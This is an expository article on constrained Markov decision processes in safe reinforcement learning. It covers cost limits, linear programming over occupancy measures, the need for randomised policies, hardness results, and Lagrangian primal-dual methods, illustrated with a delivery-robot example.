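# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning: how they work and what they fail to guarantee

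## Markov decision processes, costs and limits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker that collects rewards over time while keeping a second quantity, its cost, within a fixed limit. Operations researchers developed the theory from about 1970, and telecommunications engineers applied it to network traffic. Since the 2000s, researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, have used it to define safe behaviour. In RL, the cost usually represents harm, such as a collision or an overdose, and the limit is the average amount of harm per run of the task that the designer will accept.

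### States, actions and policies

A constrained Markov decision process extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step, the agent (the decision maker) observes the current state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. For a mobile robot, this assumption holds only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next, which may mean speed and battery charge as well as position.

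An action has an immediate payoff and also changes what the agent can do later. Feinberg and Shwartz point out in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* that the decision with the largest immediate profit may therefore be a poor one. The theory compares whole policies instead of single actions. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise. A policy could also depend on the time or the entire history, but in a finite CMDP that has a solution, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

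The score of a policy is its expected return:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The symbol E denotes an average over all sources of randomness, which are the starting state, the policy's random choices and the transitions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. Discounting is a modelling choice, and many RL experiments instead add up the rewards over episodes (runs of the task from start to finish) of fixed length. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) uses the long-run average reward per step, because computers and communication systems process so many jobs in a short time that discounting over their useful life is negligible.

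A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the best policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing them and has to learn from the states and rewards that follow its actions.

### Costs and limits

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d. The expected cumulative cost of a policy has the same form as its expected return, with costs in place of rewards:

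J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The problem is then to

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

When there are several kinds of cost, each has its own function cᵢ and its own limit dᵢ, also called a threshold or budget. A policy must stay within every limit to be feasible. If no available policy is feasible, the problem has no solution, regardless of the rewards. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, assume that at least one feasible policy exists, as most papers do.

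Cost can be any number the designer can attach to a step, such as energy, money or the dose of a drug. The simplest choice is 1 for a step on which something unsafe happens and 0 for every other step. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) uses this convention and adds up the costs of an episode without discounting. J_c(π) is then the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, so a limit of 2 allows an average of at most two unsafe steps per episode. A limit on discounted cost does not translate directly into a number of accidents, because later accidents count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as about a third of a collision.

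### A delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot might make one trip per episode and choose between two roads. A collision has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.04, or an average of four collisions per hundred trips.

| Road | Reward | Chance of a collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 0 |

There is one decision per episode, so discounting has no effect. In an ordinary MDP without the cost, the best policy would be to always take the short road and earn 10. That policy has an expected cost of 0.1, two and a half times the limit, so it is not feasible. Always taking the long road is feasible and earns 6.

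The robot can also choose between the roads at random. If it takes the short road with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.1p. The problem is to maximise 6 + 4p subject to 0.1p ≤ 0.04, so p can be at most 0.4 and the robot must take the long road on at least six trips in ten on average.

### Why costs stay apart from reward

Instead of setting a limit, a designer could subtract a fine for each collision from the reward, but the right fine is hard to choose. With a fine of 20, the short road is worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, which still beats 6, so the robot always takes it and collides on one trip in ten. With a fine of 60, the short road is worth 4 and the robot never uses it. If customers then begin to pay 20 for fast delivery, the short road is worth 14 and the robot goes back to colliding on one trip in ten, although nobody has changed the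 fine or become more tolerant of accidents. A limit of 0.04 would keep the same meaning after this change because it applies directly to collisions, whatever a delivery earns.

A designer can work out the right fine by hand in a problem with two roads, but Ray and colleagues argue that in a realistic problem there is no way to convert a desired level of safety into the correct penalty before running the learning algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, the designer sets the fine at the start and finds out later how the car drives, whereas in constrained RL the designer sets an acceptable collision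 rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit marks that point. A fixed penalty has no such cutoff, so the agent keeps giving up reward for ever smaller reductions in risk.

Ray and colleagues' other objection to penalties is that a penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, even if it yields a safe policy at the end. They argue that constraints solve this problem too, provided that the agent satisfies them throughout exploration. The CMDP framework separates cost from reward, but they acknowledge that it does not describe how to satisfy the constraints during exploration, so safety during learning depends on the algorithm.

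Someone still has to choose the limit, and the choice can be contentious. Four collisions per hundred trips would be intolerable for a car but perhaps acceptable for a slow robot that bumps into bins. Accident records and engineering standards can help with that choice, but they offer little guidance on how large a penalty should be.

### From queues and networks to Altman's book

MDPs date from the 1940s and 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz trace them to work on inventories and statistical sampling, Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, and Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, which reduce to MDPs when there is only one player. For about thirty years, most research was on dynamic programming and related methods, which find the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow.

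Dynamic programming needs a single objective, and a constraint on total cost links decisions that it treats separately. If a robot passes two risky junctions, the risk it may take at the second depends on how much of the cost limit its policy uses at the first. The values of the states beyond the second junction don't include that information. Feinberg and Shwartz conclude that dynamic programming usually cannot solve constrained problems directly, and that linear and convex programming suit them better.

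Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, dates the first linear programs for MDPs to 1960 and traces the study of MDPs with additional constraints to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. The chapter is titled "State-action frequencies and problems with constraints". State-action frequencies describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and they made constrained problems tractable. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints on these frequencies. Their algorithm removed the requirement in earlier solutions that every deterministic policy eventually settle into one recurring group of states.

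Much of the later demand came from computing and telecommunications. Beutler and Ross observed in 1985 that there was little literature on maximising average reward under overall constraints, and gave as examples limits on how often a system crashes and on the average throughput of its subsystems. In a network, throughput (the amount of traffic that gets through) conflicts with delay, because admitting more messages raises throughput but also lengthens the queues. *Optimality Results for a Simple Flow Control Problem* (1987) modelled a single queue as a CMDP that maximises throughput subject to a bound on the average queue size. The best policy is a threshold rule that admits traffic while the queue is short and refuses it when the queue is long, with the threshold set so that the average queue size equals the bound.

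Networks that carried several kinds of traffic needed several limits at once. In *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, Altman contrasts them with the old telephone system, where every call had the same requirements. Voice, video and data have different requirements for delay, loss and throughput. Under Asynchronous Transfer Mode, one standard of the period, a user could make a contract with the network that guaranteed bounds on loss and delay as long as the user's traffic kept to agreed terms. Such a contract gave engineers the limits in advance, in milliseconds and loss rates, so they didn't have to invent weights for adding delay to throughput.

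Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought this work together. It covers a single controller that minimises one cost subject to upper limits on others, in finite and infinite state spaces, and develops the linear programs and Lagrange multipliers (adjustable penalty weights) that later methods rely on. RL papers now routinely cite it as the source of the framework. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with introducing the CMDP, though Derman and Veinott had used almost the same name in 1972.

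### Adoption in reinforcement learning

Learning algorithms for constrained problems followed within a few years. In 2005 Vivek Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs. Actor-critic methods use one component to adjust the policy and another to estimate how good it is. Kushwaha and colleagues also list work by Geibel and Wysotzki from the same year, which constrained the probability of failure. In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, which applied constraints to policies represented by large neural networks.

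In 2019, Ray and colleagues called the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies a constrained learner may use. They also proposed constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing harm while it tries things out. They argued that system safety engineers already think in constraints, since these engineers identify hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and keep the system away from them. The proposal did not favour any particular algorithm. It came with Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the environment reports reward and cost separately and the user sets the cost limit.

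Ray and colleagues also reject some alternatives. They argue that limiting the variance of the return, or requiring a minimum return, mixes up task performance with safety. Another approach lets an agent enter only states it can get back from, so that every mistake is reversible. They object that this rule also excludes good actions that are irreversible, such as handing over a parcel. OpenAI was more cautious in its announcement, noting that the field had not reached a consensus on the right formalism.

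Seven years later the CMDP is the usual starting point. Kushwaha and colleagues call it the "prevalent formalism" of safe RL, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its chapter on safety around CMDPs and the algorithms for them. Research papers now introduce the model in a sentence. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), on autonomous driving, states that researchers usually model safe RL as a CMDP. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on learning from recorded data, calls the formulation common. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) explains the choice by saying that the CMDP is flexible enough to cover several other definitions of safety.

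In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and rank the limit on expected cumulative cost among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to cumulative cost having the same mathematical structure as cumulative reward. If both use the same discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their values, so an algorithm that can estimate one can estimate the other and combine the two. This convenience is part of the formulation's appeal, but it doesn't show that an average is the right thing to limit.

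Not all safe RL methods use CMDPs. *RECREG* (2026) divides safe RL into methods that build safety into the learning objective, including CMDP methods, and methods that override the agent's actions from outside. Most algorithms with provable safety are of the second kind. The 2026 textbook has a section on when not to use constrained RL.

### Dependence on the cost function and the limit

Any guarantee from a CMDP method is relative to the specified cost function and limit. If the delivery robot's cost function counts collisions with vehicles but omits pedestrians, a policy that injures pedestrians can be feasible and even optimal. Ray and colleagues address critics' objection that misspecified costs can cause unsafe behaviour just as misspecified rewards already do, so constrained RL moves the problem of conveying human intentions to a machine without solving it. They reply that techniques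 for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions, and they conjecture that learned prohibitions will transfer between tasks better than learned goals, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. However, a learned cost function can contain errors just as a handwritten one can. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer constraints from demonstrations by experts who already respect them. With these methods, the designer doesn't have to write every rule, but the result depends on what the experts happened to demonstrate.

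## Solving a constrained process by linear programming

A designer who knows the transition probabilities of a finite CMDP can compute its best policy exactly with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state, the state-action frequencies that Derman used. The action probabilities π(a | s) don't work as unknowns because the chance of reaching a later state is a product of the probabilities of earlier choices, not a weighted sum.

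### The occupancy measure

In a discounted problem, these frequencies form the occupancy measure. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines it, for a policy π and a starting distribution μ, as

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, mention that discounting can represent a process that may end at any time. If the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, then x(s, a) is the probability that s and a are the last state and action.

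Expected return weights each reward by the discounted chance of collecting it, and expected cost does the same for costs. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) = (1 − γ) J(π)  and  Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) = (1 − γ) J_c(π),

where the sums run over all pairs of state and action. Reward and cost are therefore both linear in x.

Most tables of non-negative numbers are not occupancy measures, since a robot can't spend much of its time at a junction that it rarely reaches. The total weight on a state s has two sources. The process may start there, which contributes (1 − γ) μ(s). At any later step, it can only be in s because it was in some state s′ one step before, took an action a′ and moved to s. Adding up these arrivals, each discounted by one more factor of γ, gives the flow-conservation equation

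Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs s′ and a′. There is one such equation for each state.

### The program and its scaling

The linear program is then to

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to the flow equation for every state, x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair, and

Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) dᵢ for every cost i.

A problem with 100 states, 4 actions and one cost has 400 unknowns, 100 flow equations and one cost inequality, which is small for a standard solver. To recover the policy, the designer divides each entry by the total for its state:

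π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

In a state with a total of zero, which the policy never visits, any action will do.

The factor 1 − γ on the limit is easy to omit. Kushwaha and colleagues define the normalised measure but write the constraint as Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, without the factor. Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip per step indefinitely, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 4 on discounted collisions. If it takes the short road with probability p, its average cost per step is 0.1p and its discounted total is 10p. The correct constraint is 0.1p ≤ 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, so p can be at most 0.4. Without the factor, the constraint is 0.1p ≤ 4, which holds for every p. The robot would then always take the short road, and its discounted cost would be 10 instead of at most 4.

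*On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) defines the measure without the factor 1 − γ, so it counts expected discounted visits and sums to 1/(1 − γ). The flow equations then contain μ(s) instead of (1 − γ) μ(s), and the limit stays at d. Both conventions are correct, but a program must not mix them.

The program also requires the reward and all the costs to share a single discount factor, because each discount factor has its own occupancy measure. Szepesvári cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard for n states and 2n − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

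The larger practical obstacle is the number of states. A robot that steers by camera has far too many for a table with one entry per state and action, so most learning algorithms work from the program's dual problem instead, in which each limit has a penalty weight called a Lagrange multiplier.

### The delivery robot

In the original version of the delivery problem, the robot makes one trip and the episode ends. Piunovskiy and Zhang treat such problems by adding a final state in which nothing further happens and no cost arises. Without discounting, the occupancy measure is simply the expected number of times the robot takes each road, and the limit needs no rescaling. The program is to

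maximise 10 x(short) + 6 x(long)

subject to x(short) + x(long) = 1 and 0.1 x(short) ≤ 0.04, with both unknowns non-negative.

The solution is x(short) = 0.4 and x(long) = 0.6, for a reward of 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. The robot's only feasible deterministic policy, always taking the long road, earns only 6.

### Why the current state is enough

A policy could also use memory. For example, a robot that makes many trips could take the short road until its first collision and the long road afterward. Such policies offer no advantage over stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Szepesvári's proof starts from the occupancy measure of an arbitrary policy, which satisfies the flow equations because their derivation assumed nothing about how the policy chooses actions. Dividing each entry by its state's total gives a stationary policy. The state totals of both policies satisfy the same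 linear equations, which have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward and costs.

The argument also applies to any non-negative solution of the flow equations, so every solution of the program corresponds to a policy the agent can follow.

The equivalence holds only for expected totals. Denardo and colleagues distinguish the occupancy measure from the probabilities of whole trajectories, and two policies can have the same occupancy measure but different trajectory probabilities. A stationary policy with the same average cost as a policy with memory may therefore spread that cost quite differently across episodes.

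### How much randomisation

The occupancy measures of a finite MDP form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and Denardo and colleagues note that its corners are the deterministic stationary policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner, which is why an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. A cost limit cuts the polytope and creates new corners, which generally belong to randomised policies. For the delivery robot, the polytope is a line segment with one road at each end, and the limit cuts it at 0.4.

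The number of constraints determines how much randomisation is necessary. A linear program that has an optimal solution has one in which the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, leaving aside the requirement that unknowns be non-negative. With |S| states and m costs, that makes at most |S| + m non-zero entries. Each visited state needs one action, so at most m entries are left for extra actions. (States that the policy never visits drop out of the count.)

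In *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) also proved the result for countably infinite state spaces. They showed that if any feasible policy exists, some optimal stationary policy uses at most m more actions than a deterministic one, where m is the number of constraints. With a single constraint, an optimal policy therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions, however large the problem is. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomisation only for problems with multiple constraints, but the delivery robot needs it with one constraint.

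The agent can also randomise just once, at the start, by drawing one of at most m + 1 deterministic policies and following it throughout. Denardo and colleagues add that the designer can order these policies so that each differs from the next in exactly one state.

The probabilities in such a draw usually differ from the stationary policy's action probabilities. Suppose an agent can wait in a state or leave it for good, with γ = 0.9, and tosses a fair coin at every step to decide. The equivalent draw is to wait forever with probability 1/11 and to leave at once with probability 10/11. Waiting forever produces ten discounted visits to the state and leaving at once produces one, so a small chance of waiting forever is enough to match the coin-tossing policy.

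Feinberg and Shwartz also found optimal policies that stop randomising after a finite number of steps. These policies depend on the time as well as the state, but stationary policies may have to keep randomising forever.

Some continuous problems can be solved without a randomised policy. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, study models in which no single state ever has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. Under a further condition on how quickly episodes end, deterministic stationary policies can achieve every combination of expected reward and cost that randomised ones can. If the delivery robot's state included the exact air temperature, and temperature had no effect on collisions, the robot could take the short road on the coldest 40% of days. This policy is formally deterministic,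 but the variation in temperature replaces the random choice.

### Dependence on where the process starts

In an ordinary MDP, a single deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution, because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from that state onward. This is no longer guaranteed when there is a limit on expected cost.

Suppose the delivery company opens a second depot, in the south, with a single road on which collisions never happen. The northern depot still has the short and long roads. If a fraction β of trips start in the north, and the robot takes the short road on a fraction p of those, its expected cost is 0.1βp. Under the limit of 0.04, p can be at most 0.4/β. When every trip starts in the north, the best p is 0.4. When half of them do, it is 0.8, and when at most 40% do, the robot should always take the short road. The best p changes even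 though the northern roads stay the same, because the safe trips in the south use none of the allowance and leave more of it for the north.

Szepesvári shows the same effect in an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns reward but counts against the constraint, while starting on the right counts towards meeting it. When 60% of starts are on the left, the best probability of staying there is one third, and when 80% are, it is three quarters.

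A policy that is feasible for one starting distribution can therefore break the limit under another. If the company computes p = 0.8 for an even split and then closes the southern depot, the expected cost rises to 0.08, twice the limit, even though the policy and roads are unchanged.

### When randomisation is not allowed

Many designers would rather not use a randomised policy. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which raises questions about accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the choices reproducible but would not resolve the questions about accountability and explanation. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies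 are more predictable and make it easier for several agents to coordinate.

The first drawback of a deterministic policy is lower reward. The delivery robot's reward falls from 7.6 to 6, and Szepesvári shows that the loss can be as large as the difference in reward between the best and the worst policy.

Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem harder to compute. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding an optimal deterministic policy for a constrained discounted problem is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In Szepesvári's account of the construction, each town is a state, each road out of it is an action, and the agent scores 1 whenever it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy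 always follows the same route. If the route first returns home after k steps, it has passed through k different towns, and its discounted score is 1/(1 − γᵏ). With N towns, a score of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) therefore requires a full tour. Two constraints, an upper and a lower limit on the score, force that exact value, so a method for checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

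A randomised policy can meet the same constraints without a tour. With four towns and γ = 0.5, the required score is 16/15. A route that shuttles between home and one neighbour scores 4/3, and a route that never returns home scores 1. If the network has both routes, an agent that picks the shuttle route with probability 0.2 and the other route otherwise averages exactly 16/15.

With only one constraint, the designer can easily check feasibility by ignoring the reward, finding the lowest-cost policy as in an ordinary MDP, and comparing its cost with the limit. Finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still NP-hard. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, shows how to write the knapsack problem as a CMDP. The agent considers items one at a time and takes or leaves each one, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost.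 A deterministic policy has to find the best set of whole items within the weight limit, which is the hard version of the problem. A randomised policy may take one item with a probability between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an easy linear program.

Exact methods for finding deterministic policies, such as mixed-integer programming, can take exponential time. McMahan's 2024 algorithm is faster but may give up a little reward. For any tolerance ε, it either correctly reports that no feasible deterministic policy exists or returns one whose reward is within ε of the best. It handles one constraint over a fixed number of steps H. Its policies may depend on the history, whereas those in the Hamiltonian cycle construction depend only on the current state.

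The algorithm attaches a demand v to each state, the expected reward that the agent must still collect. The agent chooses an action a and a new demand v(s′) for each possible next state, such that

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v,

and among these choices it looks for the lowest expected cost. Dividing the demand among the next states is itself as hard as a knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds demands down to a grid. Rounding down makes the demands easier to meet, which can lose some reward but cannot push the cost over the limit.

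The 2024 paper bounds the running time by a constant times H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³, where H is the number of steps, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, r is the largest absolute reward, and ε is the tolerance. For ten steps, ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is 2 × 10¹⁵ times the constant. This is the worst case, and McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result mainly settles a theoretical question that had been open for nearly 25 years.

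With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm has to relax the limits. McMahan's 2025 algorithm returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible deterministic one but may exceed each limit by up to ε. It tracks the cost the agent may still incur, instead of the reward it must still collect, so the rounding error affects the costs. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of constraints if the costs are not too large, but the exponents grow with the number of constraints.

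A designer who cannot accept the overrun can lower every limit by ε before running the algorithm. Any policy it returns will then meet the original limits. But the policy's reward is guaranteed only relative to the best policy under the tighter limits, and the algorithm might find no policy even if some policy meets the original limits.

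## Turning the constraint into a penalty with Lagrange multipliers

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets how much cost counts against reward. A learning algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ until the policy meets the cost limit.

### The Lagrangian and the dual function

For a single cost, the Lagrangian of a policy π and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − d ].

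A policy that exceeds the limit loses λ for each unit of excess, and one that stays below it gains λ for each unit to spare. Reward and cost share a discount factor, so their sums combine:

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] + λd.

The term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian for a fixed λ means solving an ordinary MDP with the penalised reward r − λc. Any standard RL algorithm can be applied to it. With several costs, each has its own multiplier and the penalties add up.

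The dual function g(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward for every λ ≥ 0, and g(λ) is therefore at least the best feasible reward. The dual value is the lowest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the best feasible reward.

If the delivery robot takes the short road with probability p, its Lagrangian is

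6 + 4p − λ(0.1p − 0.04) = 6 + 0.04λ + (4 − 0.1λ)p.

Below λ = 40, the best choice is p = 1, which gives g(λ) = 10 − 0.06λ. Above λ = 40, the best choice is p = 0, which gives g(λ) = 6 + 0.04λ. The two lines meet at λ = 40, where g reaches its minimum of 7.6. The linear program gave the same reward, so the duality gap is zero.

The slope of g is d − J_c(π), where π is the best policy for the current λ. A step downhill is

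λ ← [ λ + β ( J_c(π) − d ) ]₊,

where β is the step size and [ ]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare. Solving an MDP before every update is expensive, so primal-dual algorithms alternate small improvements of the policy with small changes to λ.

### Why the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible, meaning it satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Convex problems typically have zero gap, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 only by turning left at two junctions in a row. A policy that always turns left earns 1 and one that always turns right earns 0, but averaging their action probabilities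 gives a policy that earns 1/4, which is less than the average of their rewards, 1/2.

Their proof mixes occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. Let V(d) be the best reward under limit d, and take the best policies for two different limits. Any weighted average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy. (At the junctions, this policy turns left half the time at the first and always at the second, and earns 1/2.) Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the third policy earns the average reward at no more than the average limit. V is therefore concave, which means that its graph lies below each of its tangents. If the tangent at d has slope λ, every policy satisfies

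J(π) ≤ V(J_c(π)) ≤ V(d) + λ [ J_c(π) − d ].

Rearranging gives L(π, λ) ≤ V(d) for every policy π, so g(λ) is at most V(d), the best feasible reward. It is also at least V(d), so the two are equal.

For the delivery robot, V(d) = 6 + 40d up to d = 0.1, and its slope, 40, is the optimal multiplier. Allowing one more collision per hundred trips would raise the average reward by 0.4 per trip. If the robot had to use a deterministic policy, V would instead jump from 6 to 10 at d = 0.1. The best feasible reward would be 6 while the dual value stayed at 7.6, a gap of 1.6.

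Strict feasibility also limits how large the multiplier can be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the bound

λ* ≤ [ J(π*) − J(π̄) ] / ξ,

where λ* is an optimal multiplier, π* an optimal policy, and π̄ any policy that satisfies the constraint with ξ to spare. Always taking the long road leaves 0.04 to spare, so the bound is (7.6 − 6)/0.04 = 40, which is exact here. With a limit of zero, no policy has room to spare and every multiplier from 40 upward is optimal. The gap is still zero, because a finite linear program needs only a feasible solution for that, but an algorithm no longer has a ceiling for λ.

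### Policies with limited parameters

The proof allows any policy at all, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues suppose that the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε. They show that the dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + λB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, and B₀, B and λ all equal to 1, the loss is at most 2, out of a largest possible return of 100.

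They tested this on a grid where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved each penalised problem exactly and shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step instead. The gap widened when they forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

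Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use don't meet their condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't represent a policy that steers left around an obstacle 40% of the time and right 60% of the time, because a single bell curve centred between the two directions would often send the robot straight ahead. For these networks, ε may be too large for the bound to be useful.

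### The multiplier does not determine the policy

The same paper's convergence theorem concerns the dual value, and a good dual value does not guarantee a good policy. At λ = 40, the short road is worth 10 − 40 × 0.1 = 6, the same as the long road. Every p from 0 to 1 is then optimal for the penalised reward, including p = 1, which breaks the limit. At any other λ the robot uses only one road, so no fixed λ makes p = 0.4 the only optimal choice.

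The multiplier update therefore never settles on that policy. With β = 100, λ rises by 6 when the robot chooses the short road and falls by 4 when it chooses the long one. Starting from λ = 35, the robot takes the short road once, λ rises to 41, and this cycle then repeats forever:

| λ | Best road | Expected cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Long | 0 | 37 |
| 37 | Short | 0.1 | 43 |
| 43 | Long | 0 | 39 |
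| 39 | Short | 0.1 | 45 |
| 45 | Long | 0 | 41 |

The robot takes the short road in two rounds out of five, so its average over the cycle is the optimal 0.4, but it doesn't follow the optimal policy in any round. A smaller β keeps λ closer to 40, but the policy still jumps between the two roads.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier solves the problem, and compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play is safe if the opponent can change strategy. Similarly, the robot's Lagrangian stays at 7.6 for every λ only when p = 0.4.

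Many convergence proofs assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Szepesvári argues that this cannot work when the optimal policy is randomised, because the policy has time to reach an extreme before λ moves. In a simulation with one state and two actions, whichever variable changed more slowly converged, and the other did not. Szepesvári therefore recommends making λ change faster than the policy, but had not seen a complete analysis of that approach. Even in this small example, the approach oscillated and converged slowly.

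### Adding the multiplier to the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves in general that every optimal policy of a CMDP maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, though other policies may do so too. With λ fixed at λ*, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary MDP problem, which always has a deterministic solution. So whenever a CMDP requires randomisation, its optimal policy has the same Lagrangian value as some deterministic policy that violates the constraints or earns less reward.

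In their example, an agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability achieves this. In the penalised problem, a step at the base earns 1 and a step in each region earns that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If either is above 1, it stays forever in the region with the larger one (or in either, if they tie). If both equal 1, every policy is optimal, so the multipliers don't identify the right one.

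In response, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy π(a | s, λ) that takes the multiplier λ as an extra input and maximises r − λc for each value of λ. During deployment, the agent keeps updating λ from the costs it incurs. The researchers prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one, and that the average reward is within βB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between a step's cost and the limit. The proof assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the cost estimates are unbiased.

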